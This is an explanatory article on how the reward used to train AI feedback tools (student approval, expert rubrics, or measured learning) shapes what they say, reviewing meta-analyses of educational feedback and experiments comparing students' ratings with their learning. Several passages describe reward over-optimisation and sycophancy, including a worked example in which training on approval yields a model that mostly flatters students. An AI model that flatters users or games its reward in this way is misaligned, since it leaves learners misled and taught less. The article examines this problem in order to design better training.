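# Rewarding AI feedback for improving learning instead of winning approval

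## How feedback is judged: approval, quality and learning

Feedback is information that a person receives about how they did on a task, such as a tick in a margin, an examiner's report or a compiler's error message. Large language models now produce a great deal of it, as students paste essays, proofs, code and homework into chatbots for comment. The comments depend partly on a late stage of training, in which developers score the model's replies and adjust the model to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The score can reflect whether the person liked the reply, whether an expert would call it good teaching, or whether the learner did better afterwards. A reply can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

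### Performance and learning

When educational researchers discuss feedback, they usually mean formative feedback. *Focus on Formative Feedback* (Shute, 2008), a review of more than a hundred publications, defines this as information communicated to a learner to change their thinking or behaviour so that they learn better. Feedback often fails to do this, and about a third of the studies in two large meta-analyses found that it had negative effects. Shute also adopts an older division of feedback into verification, which tells the learner whether their answer is right, and elaboration, which gives them further help, such as a hint, a worked example or a discussion of their particular error.

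Judging whether feedback has worked requires distinguishing performance from learning. Performance is how well someone does now, perhaps with help, while learning is what they can later do alone. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, reviewed decades of experiments in which the two diverged. In a 1969 experiment, people practised climbing a ladder with either long or short rests. The group with short rests was more tired and climbed fewer rungs during training, but had caught up when tested after a delay. The divergence is sharper in other experiments, where the practice conditions that produce the most errors are often the ones that produce the most learning, so judging by practice performance alone would favour the wrong method.

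Learning has two parts, retention and transfer. Pan and Bjork (2020) describe retention as keeping knowledge or skill over weeks, months and years, and transfer as applying it in situations other than the one in which the person practised. Near transfer is a modest form of transfer in which the person solves a new problem that needs the same method. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) build such problems by changing the numbers or the surface story and keeping the structure of the solution. For example, a student who has practised 3(x − 2) = 12 might then be given 5(x + 1) = 20.

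Two measures recur in this research. A learning gain is the improvement from a test before the help to a test after it. An effect size, written d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. If one class averages 70 and another 66, and the standard deviation is 10, then d = 0.4. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the higher-scoring class would outscore about 66% of the other class.

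### One mistake, four messages

A student has to solve 3(x − 2) = 12. She multiplies the x by 3 but not the 2, gets 3x − 2 = 12, and answers 14/3. The correct answer is 6. Here are four messages she might receive.

- **A:** "You have a real talent for algebra. Keep going!"
- **B:** "Wrong."
- **C:** "Multiply out the bracket to get 3x − 6 = 12. Then 3x = 18, so x = 6."
- **D:** "Look at the bracket again. What does the 3 multiply?"

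In Shute's terms, B only verifies, while C and D elaborate. C gives a full solution, and D gives a hint aimed at the error. A neither verifies nor elaborates. The table lists four scores for each message. All the scores are invented and represent averages over many students who make this mistake.

| Message | Immediate approval | Expert rubric score | Chance of solving the same problem next | Chance of solving a new one a week later |
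|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: praises talent | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B: says "wrong" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C: gives the solution | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| D: asks about the bracket | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The pattern has some basis in research, even if the scores are invented. Message C scores a perfect 1.0 on the same problem because the student can copy it out, but only 0.4 a week later because copying doesn't require understanding brackets. Shute describes a similar result from an experiment by Phye and Sanders. Students who received the correct answer did better on a retention task than students who received general advice, but not detectably better on a transfer task. The low scores for A fit the theory Kluger and DeNisi (1996) proposed in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* that feedback works less well as it draws attention away from the task and towards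 the self.

The messages rank A, C, D, B by approval and C, D, B, A by success on the same problem. The rubric and the delayed test both give D, C, B, A, but D only narrowly beats C on the rubric, 0.8 to 0.7, while its score on the test a week later is 50% higher than C's. The example assumes this matching order, which means assuming that the rubric's writers correctly guessed what helps people learn. For a real rubric, that would have to be shown.

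### How reward training works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which starts with a model that has learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Given a question, this model continues it with more text of the kind found on web pages. Developers first train it on examples of questions with good answers, so that it replies instead.

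Next they collect comparisons, in which the model writes two or more replies to the same prompt and a person or another language model picks the best one. Comparisons are popular because it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The chosen reply may still be incorrect, since it only has to be better than the others.

The third step turns the comparisons into a number. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every reply a score r, on the assumption that the gap between two scores fixes how often judges prefer one reply to the other:

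P(A preferred to D) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_D))

Suppose 80% of students prefer the praise in message A to the question in message D. The formula then requires A's score to exceed D's by ln 4, or about 1.39. Training finds that gap by adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the two scores start equal, the model initially predicts that half of students will pick each message. Each choice of A widens the gap a little and each choice of D narrows it, until the two effects balance at 1.39. Adding ten to every score would change no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gaps between scores. Once trained, the reward model can score replies that no person has seen.

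The last step is reinforcement learning. The main model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward only approximates what they want. Too much optimisation for the score can make replies worse even as the score rises, a problem called over-optimisation. Sycophancy is one known form of this, as in the April 2025 ChatGPT update.

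Preference optimisation, usually in the form called DPO, has the same goal but uses no separate reward model. It trains the main model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. This is simpler and takes less compute. Lambert rates its results slightly below those of reinforcement learning, and considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the data.

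Rewards can also be based on data other than people's preferences. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer and assign the reward. Open-ended work can be scored with a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how a rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria, an LLM judge (a language model acting as marker) assesses each criterion, and the results are combined into one number. For tasks with no automatic check, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision. Feedback falls between these cases, because a program can't check whether "What does the 3 multiply?" is a good comment but can easily check whether the student's next answer is 6.

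### What each score would teach the model

The penalty for drifting lets us calculate where training would end up. If β is the strength of the penalty and r is the reward, the model that maximizes the combined objective gives each reply a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). We can apply this to a model that starts out equally likely to send each of the four messages, with β set to 0.1 and each column of the table used in turn as the reward.

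| Reward | A | B | C | D | Resulting chance of solving a new problem a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.38 |
| Immediate approval | 70% | under 1% | 26% | 4% | 0.27 |
| Expert rubric score | under 1% | under 1% | 27% | 73% | 0.54 |
| Same problem next | under 1% | under 1% | 88% | 12% | 0.42 |
| New problem a week later | 2% | 4% | 11% | 83% | 0.56 |

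Every row uses the same algorithm, starting model and student. Training on approval produces a model that mostly flatters, and students learn less from it than from the untrained model. Training on the next attempt produces a model that mostly gives students the answer. Training on the rubric works almost as well as training on the delayed test, but only because the example assumed a good rubric. With a weaker penalty, each model would more often send the message that earns it the most reward, and the approval-trained model would send almost nothing but praise.

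### Which column can anyone measure?

The four columns are not equally easy to fill in, so developers cannot simply train on the last one. They need to work out which column they can measure well enough to train on.

A chat application can easily ask for approval by putting a thumbs-up button under every reply, but the resulting ratings can be sparse and mostly positive. *Supporting Tutors in the Gig Economy with Automated Feedback* (2026) examined learners' ratings of lessons on the tutoring platform Ringle. A substantial share of lessons had no rating, and the ratings learners did give were heavily concentrated at the positive end. Human tutors taught those lessons, but the difficulty is general. If nearly everything gets top marks, the marks carry little information about whether one piece of feedback is better than another.

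Data from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley, cover all of the first three columns. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,235 code submissions and the AI comments that students received when their code failed a test. An LLM judge scored each comment on eight points of teaching quality, including whether it located the mistake and whether it withheld the answer. A judge also compared each submission with the next to see which sentences of the comment had influenced the student's edits and whether the student had applied them correctly. Students could also rate each comment for helpfulness, and did so for about 38% of submissions.

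The course used one AI tutor in autumn 2024 and a revised one, which targeted known misconceptions, in autumn 2025. The two scored similarly on the teaching rubric, with the revised tutor modestly ahead on most points. The differences were much larger in the students' next submissions. The share of the tutor's sentences that influenced an edit was higher for the revised tutor on every assignment, by 9 to 21 percentage points. Students' success rate in applying the advice changed less consistently, rising from 26% to 56% on the first assignment but falling from 60% to 56% on the fourth. Different students took the course each year, so these differences may not be due to the tutor alone.

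Students' ratings were more closely related to what happened in the next submission than to the rubric. This is probably partly due to the wording of the scale. Its top two options were "helpful, all fixed" and "helpful, not all fixed", so a student choosing between them was reporting on the bug as well as on the comment. Niousha and colleagues state that they do not take perceived helpfulness as a sign of learning, and they used no later test that could have shown whether it was one.

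Every comment can be given a rubric score, but relying on the scores means trusting the AI judge. In the Berkeley study, two people labelled a sample of 20 interactions, and their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's agreement with people was lower, at 0.65 and 0.44. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human judgements are noisy but not very biased, while AI judgements are consistent but biased. Bias may be worse than noise for training, because noise tends to average out over many examples, while a model can learn to exploit a consistent bias.

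Judging feedback by the student's next attempt is easy wherever a machine can mark the work, and the judgment is based on something the student did. The weakness of this measure is that message C gets a perfect score because it does the student's thinking for them.

The remaining option is to test the student a week later, without help. By then she has had other lessons and perhaps dozens of other messages, and credit for a single result has to be divided among all of them. Ordinary preference training has no way to use a result that arrives so late. Macina and colleagues point out that judges who score one reply at a time reward immediate help, so a tutor scores lower if it holds back the answer or asks a question whose value appears several turns later. They instead use a simulated student, a language model that takes a test on a near-transfer problem as soon as the conversation ends. It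 is always available and can take the test sixteen times, but they acknowledge that a tutor that succeeds with it may not succeed with people.

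## What reviews of feedback studies found

A developer who can't wait a week to test every student could instead train a model to give the kinds of feedback that helped people in past experiments. Researchers have run experiments on feedback for more than a century, and several teams have pooled the results in meta-analyses. A meta-analysis converts each study's result into an effect size and averages the effect sizes, usually giving more weight to more precise studies. It can also compare groups of studies, such as those where the feedback included praise and those where it didn't.

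### The 1996 review

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists assumed that feedback almost always helps. *Feedback Interventions*, a 1998 paper by Kluger and DeNisi, traces this belief to Edward Thorndike and R. B. Ammons. Under the law of effect that Thorndike proposed in 1913, news of success acts as a reward and news of failure as a punishment, so either should improve performance. In 1956 Ammons surveyed fifty years of research and concluded that knowing one's results increases both learning and motivation. Part of his evidence on motivation was that people often like to receive feedback, but Kluger and DeNisi object that wanting to hear feedback is different from wanting to improve. Ammons also left out some unfavorable results, including one from the psychologist Pressey, who had built a mechanical device that showed students at once whether their answers to multiple-choice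 exams were correct. Ammons reported that the device usually improved learning, but not that Pressey had found it made students worse at learning Russian vocabulary.

Kluger and DeNisi's own meta-analysis, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, covered far more of the literature. They started from about 3,000 papers and technical reports, many of which had nothing to do with education. They excluded any study that lacked a control group, mixed feedback with another treatment, had fewer than ten participants, did not measure performance, or gave too little detail to calculate an effect size. This left 131 reports, which yielded 607 effect sizes from 23,663 observations.

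On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations. But in more than a third of the comparisons, people who received feedback did worse than people who received none. After further exclusions, 32% of the effects were still negative.

Some negative results would turn up by chance even if feedback always helped. Each effect size in the review is based on an average of 39 observations. If the true effect were always 0.41, and every experiment compared two groups of about 20 people, random differences between the groups would make roughly 10% of the results negative. Chance would therefore not explain most of the negative results. Each effect is a difference between group averages, and some reports contributed several effects, so the negative results do not mean that feedback harmed a third of the people who got it.

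Kluger and DeNisi found no average difference in effect between telling people that they had succeeded and telling them that they had failed, which counts against the explanation that criticism hurts and good news helps. They suggest that either kind of message sets off two reactions. The further people are above a standard, the more pleasant they find the news and the more their thoughts stray from the task. The further they are from the standard in either direction, the more aroused they become and the more they think about the task. These reactions may affect performance differently, which would explain why good and bad news have about the same average effect.

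### Where feedback directs attention

Kluger and DeNisi also proposed feedback intervention theory to explain when feedback fails. According to the theory, people regulate their behavior by comparing feedback with a goal or standard and trying to close the gap. They can attend to only a few gaps at once, and feedback changes which ones.

Attention can focus on three levels. At the lowest level, the student with the algebra problem thinks about details of the task, such as what the 3 multiplies. At the middle level, she thinks about the task as a whole and how hard to work at it. At the highest level, she thinks about herself and whether she is any good at mathematics. According to the theory, feedback works less well as it moves attention up these levels. Thinking about oneself uses mental capacity that the task needs and stirs up emotions that can interfere. Praise for talent should therefore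 cause similar problems to a humiliating remark, even though praise is much more pleasant to receive.

To test the theory, Kluger and DeNisi compared the average effect of feedback with and without various features.

| Feature | Average d with the feature | Average d without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shows progress since the last attempt | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Gives the correct solution | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Contains praise | 0.09 | 0.34 |
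| Discourages the person | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| High threat to self-esteem (against low) | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Complex task (against simple) | 0.03 | 0.55 |

Most of these findings fit that explanation. Praise, discouragement and threats to self-esteem all draw attention to the self, and all were associated with weaker effects. Information about progress lets people compare their work with their last attempt, and it was associated with an effect about twice as large.

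The biggest gap in the table is between simple tasks, where feedback had a sizeable average effect, and complex ones, where it had almost none. Kluger and DeNisi also report that feedback worked better on tasks people already knew well, and conclude that those who most need feedback probably benefit least from the usual kinds. These results are discouraging for anyone designing feedback on essays or proofs, which are relatively complex tasks.

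Their explanation is that a complex task leaves no spare mental capacity, so a distraction does more damage. On a simple task, thinking about oneself might even help, as an audience can. They admit they have no theory of which features of a task matter. They also suspect that averages hide opposite effects on different parts of the same task. In an unpublished experiment by B. Kairi, participants had to pick out the light that was farthest from two others. When an experimenter sat next to them, they moved their finger to the light faster but took slightly longer to start moving, though the delay was not statistically significant. The experiment varied whether an observer was present, not the feedback, so it only illustrates the possibility.

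### Hattie and Timperley's four levels

The education researchers John Hattie and Helen Timperley developed a related scheme in their 2007 review, *The Power of Feedback*. As *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) describes it, feedback can address what the goal is, how the learner is doing, or what to do next, at any of four levels. Here is how feedback at each level might look for the student who answered 14/3.

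- **Task:** "That's incorrect. The answer is 6." This concerns whether the work is right.
- **Process:** "When a number stands in front of a bracket, multiply everything inside the bracket by it." This concerns the method.
- **Self-regulation:** "Put your answer back into the original equation. Do the two sides match?" This concerns how she monitors her own work. With 14/3 the left side comes to 8 and not 12, so she can find out for herself that something went wrong.
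- **Self:** "You have a real talent for algebra." This concerns her as a person.

The boundaries between levels are not always clear. The hint in message D, a question about what the 3 multiplies, concerns one bracket in one problem but also a general step in the method, so two careful markers could reasonably assign it to different levels.

Both schemes rank comments about the self lowest, for somewhat different reasons. Kluger and DeNisi object mainly that praise distracts. Hattie and Timperley argue that it usually contains little information about the task, as reported in *Teacher Feedback Practices, Student Feedback Motivation, and Feedback Behavior* (Gan, An and Liu, 2021). The difference matters when a message combines praise with a good hint, as chatbot messages often do. Praise that distracts will weaken the hint, while praise that is only uninformative should leave it as effective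 as it would be alone. The 1996 figures support the distraction explanation only if the messages with praise were otherwise as informative as those without, and the averages don't show whether they were.

Gan and colleagues also cite the psychologist Carol Dweck, who argues that praising effort, perseverance or strategy, rather than talent, keeps students focused on things they can control. In *The Future of Feedback*, a report on a meeting of 50 researchers, Meyer, Köller and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence on praise as mixed. Praise can raise motivation when it recognises effort or signals progress, but can reduce engagement when it implies that the learner has already reached the goal. This evidence does not support a rule against all praise.

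### The 2020 meta-analysis

Hattie and Timperley put the average effect of feedback at 0.79, which is very large for education. They averaged earlier meta-analyses, so a study included in more than one of them could count several times. Wisniewski and colleagues, including Hattie, instead analyzed the individual studies, using 994 effects from 435 educational studies with about 61,000 participants. The average was 0.55, and 17% of the effects were negative. Removing 35 extreme values lowered the average to 0.48.

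Some of the extreme values were barely believable. An earlier meta-analysis of music as a reward had reported an effect size of 11.98 for one experiment, but that experiment's published report did not include the standard deviations needed to calculate it.

Wisniewski and colleagues found that 17% of effects were negative, compared with over a third in the 1996 review. The choice of studies probably explains part of the gap. Wisniewski and colleagues included studies that tested the same people before and after feedback, with no control group. Such studies rarely show harm because people often improve with practice anyway. Their effects averaged 0.63, compared with 0.42 for controlled studies. Effects also averaged higher in journal articles (0.49) than in dissertations (0.36), and the journal results were skewed in the way one would expect if weak and negative findings had gone unpublished.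 The real share of feedback that lowers achievement may therefore be higher than 17%.

The 2020 review also sorts feedback into three types. Reward or punishment attaches a pleasant or unpleasant consequence to the work and carries very little information. Corrective feedback shows learners whether they were right and what the correct answer is. High-information feedback adds guidance, including on self-regulation.

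| Type of feedback | Number of effects | Average d | 95% confidence interval | Variation beyond chance (I²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 | 69% |
| Corrective | 238 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 | 81% |
| High-information | 42 | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 | 74% |

The confidence interval shows how precisely the studies estimate the average effect, not how much individual effects differ. I² is the share of the variation between results that is not due to chance. It is high in every row, so the type of feedback leaves much of the variation in effects unexplained.

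If the true effects within each type of feedback follow a bell curve, the figures in the table give rough estimates that about 30% of reward-or-punishment interventions would have a negative effect, compared with 20% of corrective feedback and 2% of high-information feedback. The effects of high-information feedback would still range from almost zero to nearly two standard deviations. If these estimates are roughly right, high-information feedback is better partly because it seldom does harm.

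Effects on motivation followed a similar pattern. About 21% of them were negative, and rewards or punishments were responsible for most of those.

The two reviews broadly agree, but they are not independent. Wisniewski and colleagues obtained the original data behind the 1996 review and reused the studies from educational settings, so both reviews include some of the same experiments.

### Does specific, task-level feedback help?

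Much of the research suggests that specific, task-level feedback helps. Meyer and colleagues report that, across meta-analyses and various learning outcomes, explanations, hints and worked examples do better than telling learners only whether they were right or what the answer was. But each part of the claim that specific, task-level feedback helps goes somewhat beyond what the reviews found.

Thorndike's law of effect suggests that more specific feedback should work better, but Kluger and DeNisi note that some data contradict this. Other researchers then proposed that a moderate amount of detail is best, and the evidence for that was also inconsistent. A longer list of errors is more specific than a short one, but it also gives the learner more to attend to.

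"Task-level" is also doubtful, at least in Hattie and Timperley's sense. Corrective feedback fits the task level most closely, and its average effect is less than half that of high-information feedback. The reason for the difference is unclear. Wisniewski and colleagues define high-information feedback in their methods section as corrective feedback with added information on self-regulation, but write in their discussion that it only sometimes contains such information. They also classified studies from the abstracts, which may not describe the feedback in much detail, and only 319 of the 959 effects left after removing extreme values appear under any of the three types. Only six effects in the 1996 review concerned feedback on process, so neither review shows how much a comment on method adds to a comment on the answer.

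Another problem is that the features in the 1996 table are correlated. Suppose that praise makes no difference, and that feedback has an effect of 0.03 on every complex task and 0.55 on every simple one. If 80% of the studies with praise used complex tasks, those studies would average 0.13. If 40% of the studies without praise used complex tasks, they would average 0.34. The real averages were 0.09 and 0.34, so a feature with no effect could look almost as harmful as praise does in the table. The 80% and 40% are invented, but comparing separate studies can't rule out this kind of imbalance as the explanation. An experiment could rule it out by randomly adding praise to otherwise identical feedback.

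Most effects in the 1996 review are effects on performance, and Kluger and DeNisi's theory is mostly about motivation and doesn't cover the learning that feedback produces. This matters most for the finding that giving the correct solution is associated with a larger effect, because a solution that students can copy, like message C, may improve their performance without teaching them much.

Some evidence suggests that the measured effect of feedback depends a good deal on when students are tested. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1995 meta-analysis by Azevedo and Bernard of feedback in computer-based instruction. The average effect was 0.80 in 22 studies that tested students immediately, but 0.35 in nine studies that tested them after a delay. These were separate sets of results, so forgetting may not explain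 the whole difference. Even so, using the immediate figure to estimate lasting learning could overstate it by about a factor of two.

Researchers at the meeting that Meyer and colleagues describe reached no consensus on what makes feedback effective across settings. Some warned that many of the underlying studies were too small and that the meta-analyses might be biased. Participants called for a large international trial, with methods registered in advance, to compare several kinds of feedback at many sites. Until someone runs that trial, it is safest to draw only modest conclusions from the reviews. Feedback that explains an error probably helps more than a mark alone, and feedback that threatens or flatters the person probably helps less. These conclusions are useful for writing a model's scoring criteria, but not for choosing between two sensible explanations of the same mistake.

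### Reviews of feedback from computers and AI

Most of these findings predate modern AI, and half of the effects in the 2020 review date from 1985 or earlier. Newer work on computer feedback gives similar averages. Brummer, de Boer and colleagues, in *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors*, found an average effect of 0.41 across 116 interventions that delivered feedback digitally. Kaliisa and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Fleckenstein and others, which put the effect of automated feedback on students' writing at 0.55, again with large differences between studies.

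Kaliisa and colleagues compared AI feedback with feedback from people. They found 41 studies, with 4,813 students, in which some students received feedback from AI and others from a teacher or another student. They measured effects in Hedges' g, a version of d that corrects for small samples. On tests taken only after the feedback, students given AI feedback scored higher, with a g of 0.25 and a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.60. They also improved more from an earlier test to a later one, with a g of 0.36 and an interval from −0.37 to 1.1. Neither difference was statistically significant.

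Kaliisa and colleagues rightly warn against concluding that AI and human feedback are equally good. The interval for improvement includes both a sizeable disadvantage and a large advantage. The results also varied so much that a new study of improvement could plausibly find anything from −2.21 to 2.93, a range too wide to guide any decision. Even if AI feedback were as good as human feedback, that would be a weak reason to recommend it, because human feedback has often failed to help.

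In a subgroup analysis by Kaliisa and colleagues, AI feedback produced less improvement than feedback from other students, by 0.82, and more than feedback from teachers, by 0.72, though neither figure was significant alone. They describe the contrast as an advantage of teachers over peers, but under their convention that positive numbers favour AI, it suggests the opposite. Wisniewski and colleagues also found a larger average effect for feedback between students, 0.85, than for feedback from teachers, 0.47, although the figure for students came from only eight studies. The groups are too small for either result to support firm conclusions.

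A bigger limitation is that few of the studies used generative AI. Kaliisa and colleagues, who searched for studies in January 2024, classed only five of the 41 as using generative AI, such as ChatGPT, while 20 used rule-based systems, such as grammar checkers. Some 33 were about language and writing. The review therefore provides little evidence about today's models, or about feedback on proofs and code. Individual studies of newer tools have had mixed results. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) mentions a Java course in which students improved their assignments more after feedback from an instructor than after feedback from GPT-4, without knowing which they had received. It also mentions a study of writing in which the two led to similar results.

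Feedback from generative AI can also be inaccurate, a problem the older reviews had less reason to consider. The Center for Assessment's *Evaluating Generative AI Feedback in Classroom Assessment* points out that feedback research often assumes that feedback is accurate. A language model may misread what a student wrote, apply a criterion that is not in the assignment, or comment on a structure that isn't in the essay. A confident, specific and task-focused comment with one of these errors would follow the advice drawn from the reviews and still mislead the student.

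Findings about praise may not carry over to AI either. Vu and colleagues had one human tutor help 27 programming students in two text sessions, but told the students that the tutor in one session was an AI. The students' ratings of the two sessions did not differ significantly, but in interviews some described the supposed AI's praise as artificial. In an earlier study that Vu and colleagues cite, some students who thought their feedback came from a computer dismissed its praise because they assumed it gave everyone the same compliments. Praise that students ignore might distract them less than a teacher's praise would, but it would also encourage them less.

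Kaliisa and colleagues also pooled 12 articles on what students thought of the feedback. The measures included ratings of clarity and usefulness and, in some cases, counts of likes. Students rated AI feedback slightly lower than human feedback, by 0.20, but the interval ran from −0.67 to 0.27. They rated AI feedback better in more recent studies, with an average rise of 0.09 per year of publication. Students' performance showed no such trend, so there is no sign that feedback became more effective as students came to like it more. However, with so few studies, a real improvement in performance could easily have gone unnoticed.

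Vu and colleagues cite a 2021 review by van der Kleij and Lipnevich, which found limited and inconsistent evidence that students' perceptions of feedback predict whether they use it or learn from it. Gan and colleagues surveyed 308 students of English at two Chinese universities and found that, at both, students who acted more on feedback were more satisfied with the course. These students also did better in the exam at the less prestigious university, but at the more prestigious one, acting on feedback had no significant direct effect on exam results.

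## Experiments that compare learners' ratings with their learning

Surveys can show whether satisfied students get better marks, but not whether students prefer the teaching that helps them most, because a student who already knows the subject may both enjoy the course and do well in the exam. A better test is to teach comparable students in two ways and collect ratings and test scores after each. A reward model makes a similar comparison when it predicts which of two replies is better.

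### A physics class that felt worse and worked better

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, ran such an experiment in introductory physics courses at Harvard, with 149 students in all over two semesters. In the twelfth week of term, they randomly split each course into two groups for two class meetings. At the first, on static equilibrium, one group had an active class and the other a lecture. At the second, on fluids, the groups swapped. Because every student experienced both methods in this crossover design, a difference in ability between the groups can't explain the result.

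Both groups received the same handouts, slides and solutions. In the lecture, the instructor solved the example problems while students listened and filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked around asking questions and offering help. They saw the solution only after trying the problem. For the student with the algebra mistake, the lecture would be like getting the worked solution in message C straight away, while the active class would be like having to try again first.

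At the end of each class, students rated their agreement with four statements, including "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", and then took a 12-question test. The instructors had not seen the test, and its author had not seen the lesson materials. Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. They also enjoyed the lecture more, thought its instructor more effective, and were more inclined to want all their physics courses taught that way.

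If ratings and scores both roughly follow bell curves, a randomly chosen rating of the lecture would be higher than one of the active class about 65% of the time, but a randomly chosen student from the active class would outscore one from the lecture about 63% of the time. A reward model trained on these ratings would therefore learn to give higher rewards to the method that taught less.

Deslauriers and colleagues think that students wrongly took a smooth explanation as a sign that they understood, and the effort of the active class as a sign that they weren't learning. Beginners are especially likely to misjudge their learning in this way, because judging whether you can solve a problem takes much the same knowledge as solving it. In follow-up interviews with 17 students, 15 described the active classes as disjointed, 14 mentioned frustration or confusion, and 10 had worried that their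 mistakes would go uncorrected. None complained about group work. Deslauriers and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment in which people watched a five-minute video of either a fluent or a halting lecturer. Those who watched the halting lecturer expected to remember less, but both groups remembered the same amount.

Their statistical evidence for this explanation is weaker. Students who considered the instructor effective felt they had learned 0.51 standard deviations more, and once the analysis controlled for this, the type of class made no significant difference to felt learning. Deslauriers and colleagues treat "effective" as a measure of fluency because students told interviewers they took it to mean clear, organised and smooth. But a student who simply liked the class would probably agree that the instructor was effective and that they had learned a lot, so the two answers could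 be correlated even if fluency had no effect.

Students who knew more physics beforehand rated their own learning more in line with their test scores. Deslauriers and colleagues infer that less prepared students elsewhere would misjudge their learning even more. Students in a trial of AI tutoring in Turkey also misjudged theirs.

### The opposite result in medical school

*Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) adapted the Harvard design and questionnaire for 146 second-year students at Baylor College of Medicine. The sessions covered high blood pressure and reading electrocardiograms. In the lecture, the instructor presented patient cases and talked through multiple-choice questions about them. In the interactive session, teams of four to six students had a minute or two to choose an answer before the instructor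 explained it.

Students again scored higher after the active version, by 0.27 standard deviations. But this time they also felt they had learned more from it, by 0.56 standard deviations. The gap at Harvard was the same size but in the opposite direction.

Boedeker and colleagues suggest that the results may have differed because of the subject, or because medical students, who already have a degree and a year of medical school, may be better judges of their own learning. But the medical students also had an easier time, discussing multiple-choice questions for a minute or two while the physics students struggled with problems they did not at first know how to solve. The medical students had also worked in teams during their first year. Perhaps students at both institutions rated how the class felt, and at Baylor the more pleasant class happened to be the more effective one.

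The results for stronger and weaker students give this some support. The model's coefficients imply that the interactive session raised test scores by about 0.48 standard deviations among students with below-median grades, but by only 0.05 among the rest. Felt learning rose by about 0.64 in the weaker group and 0.48 in the stronger one. The stronger students thus felt they had learned much more from a session that barely changed their scores. If they had judged their own learning accurately, they should have reported a smaller benefit, although estimates for half a class are imprecise.

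Other studies of active teaching don't settle which result is more typical. *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) randomly assigned tutorial groups to an active or a conventional statistics workshop. The active workshop led to more knowledge and confidence but not to higher satisfaction, although a study of 39 students could easily have missed a real difference in satisfaction.

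For *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* (2021), Park, Harlow and colleagues surveyed 4,257 students in 25 science and mathematics classes at a large public university. About 77% of students in lecture-based classes agreed that they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in active ones. The gap would have been about two percentage points wider if students had not rated the instructors of the active classes as better at running group work. This resembles the Harvard result, but Park and colleagues did not assign students to classes at random or compare how much the two groups learned, so the students in the active classes may in fact have learned less.

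Ratings can also change when the teaching stays the same. In a later Harvard course, an instructor gave a 20-minute talk near the start of term about why active classes can feel unproductive. By the end of term, over 65% of students reported that their view of active learning had improved. The course had no comparison group, so some of them might have changed their minds without the talk.

### Ratings of university teachers

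Universities have used student ratings of teachers for decades, often in hiring and promotion decisions, so there is much more evidence about them than about ratings of single lessons. Researchers usually take a course with many sections, each with its own teacher but all with the same final exam. They check whether the sections that gave their teachers higher average ratings also got higher average marks.

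In 1981 Peter Cohen pooled 68 such studies and reported a correlation of 0.43 between ratings and learning, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Universities and researchers cited this result for decades as proof that ratings work. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, argue that the correlation was mostly an artefact of small studies. Over a third of Cohen's studies covered ten or fewer sections, and he gave them the same weight as the large ones. With five sections, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will mostly be ones that found very large correlations by chance.

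Uttl and colleagues collected 97 studies and corrected for this. They also separately analyzed the 34 studies that controlled for students' earlier knowledge or ability, since students rarely end up in sections at random. To match the task of a reward model, the last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that, of two teachers picked at random, the one with the higher rating also had the higher-scoring students. This assumes that both measures follow bell curves.

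| Estimate | Correlation | Chance that the higher-rated teacher's students did better |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's 1981 review | 0.43 | 64% |
| All 97 studies | 0.23 | 57% |
| All 97, corrected for small-study effects | 0.12 | 54% |
| The 34 with ability controls, corrected | −0.06 | 48% |

The confidence interval for the last correlation runs from −0.17 to 0.07, so on average ratings were nearly useless for predicting how much students learned. The ratings were averaged over whole classes, which should make them less noisy than one person's thumbs-up. But the correlation might be low partly because teachers who follow the same outline and prepare students for the same exam don't differ much in effectiveness. Ratings might be more useful for distinguishing a very good teacher from a very bad one.

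*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used data from the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors and requires them to take follow-on courses. Students' ratings of a professor predicted how well they did in that professor's course, but poorly predicted how well they did in the follow-on courses.

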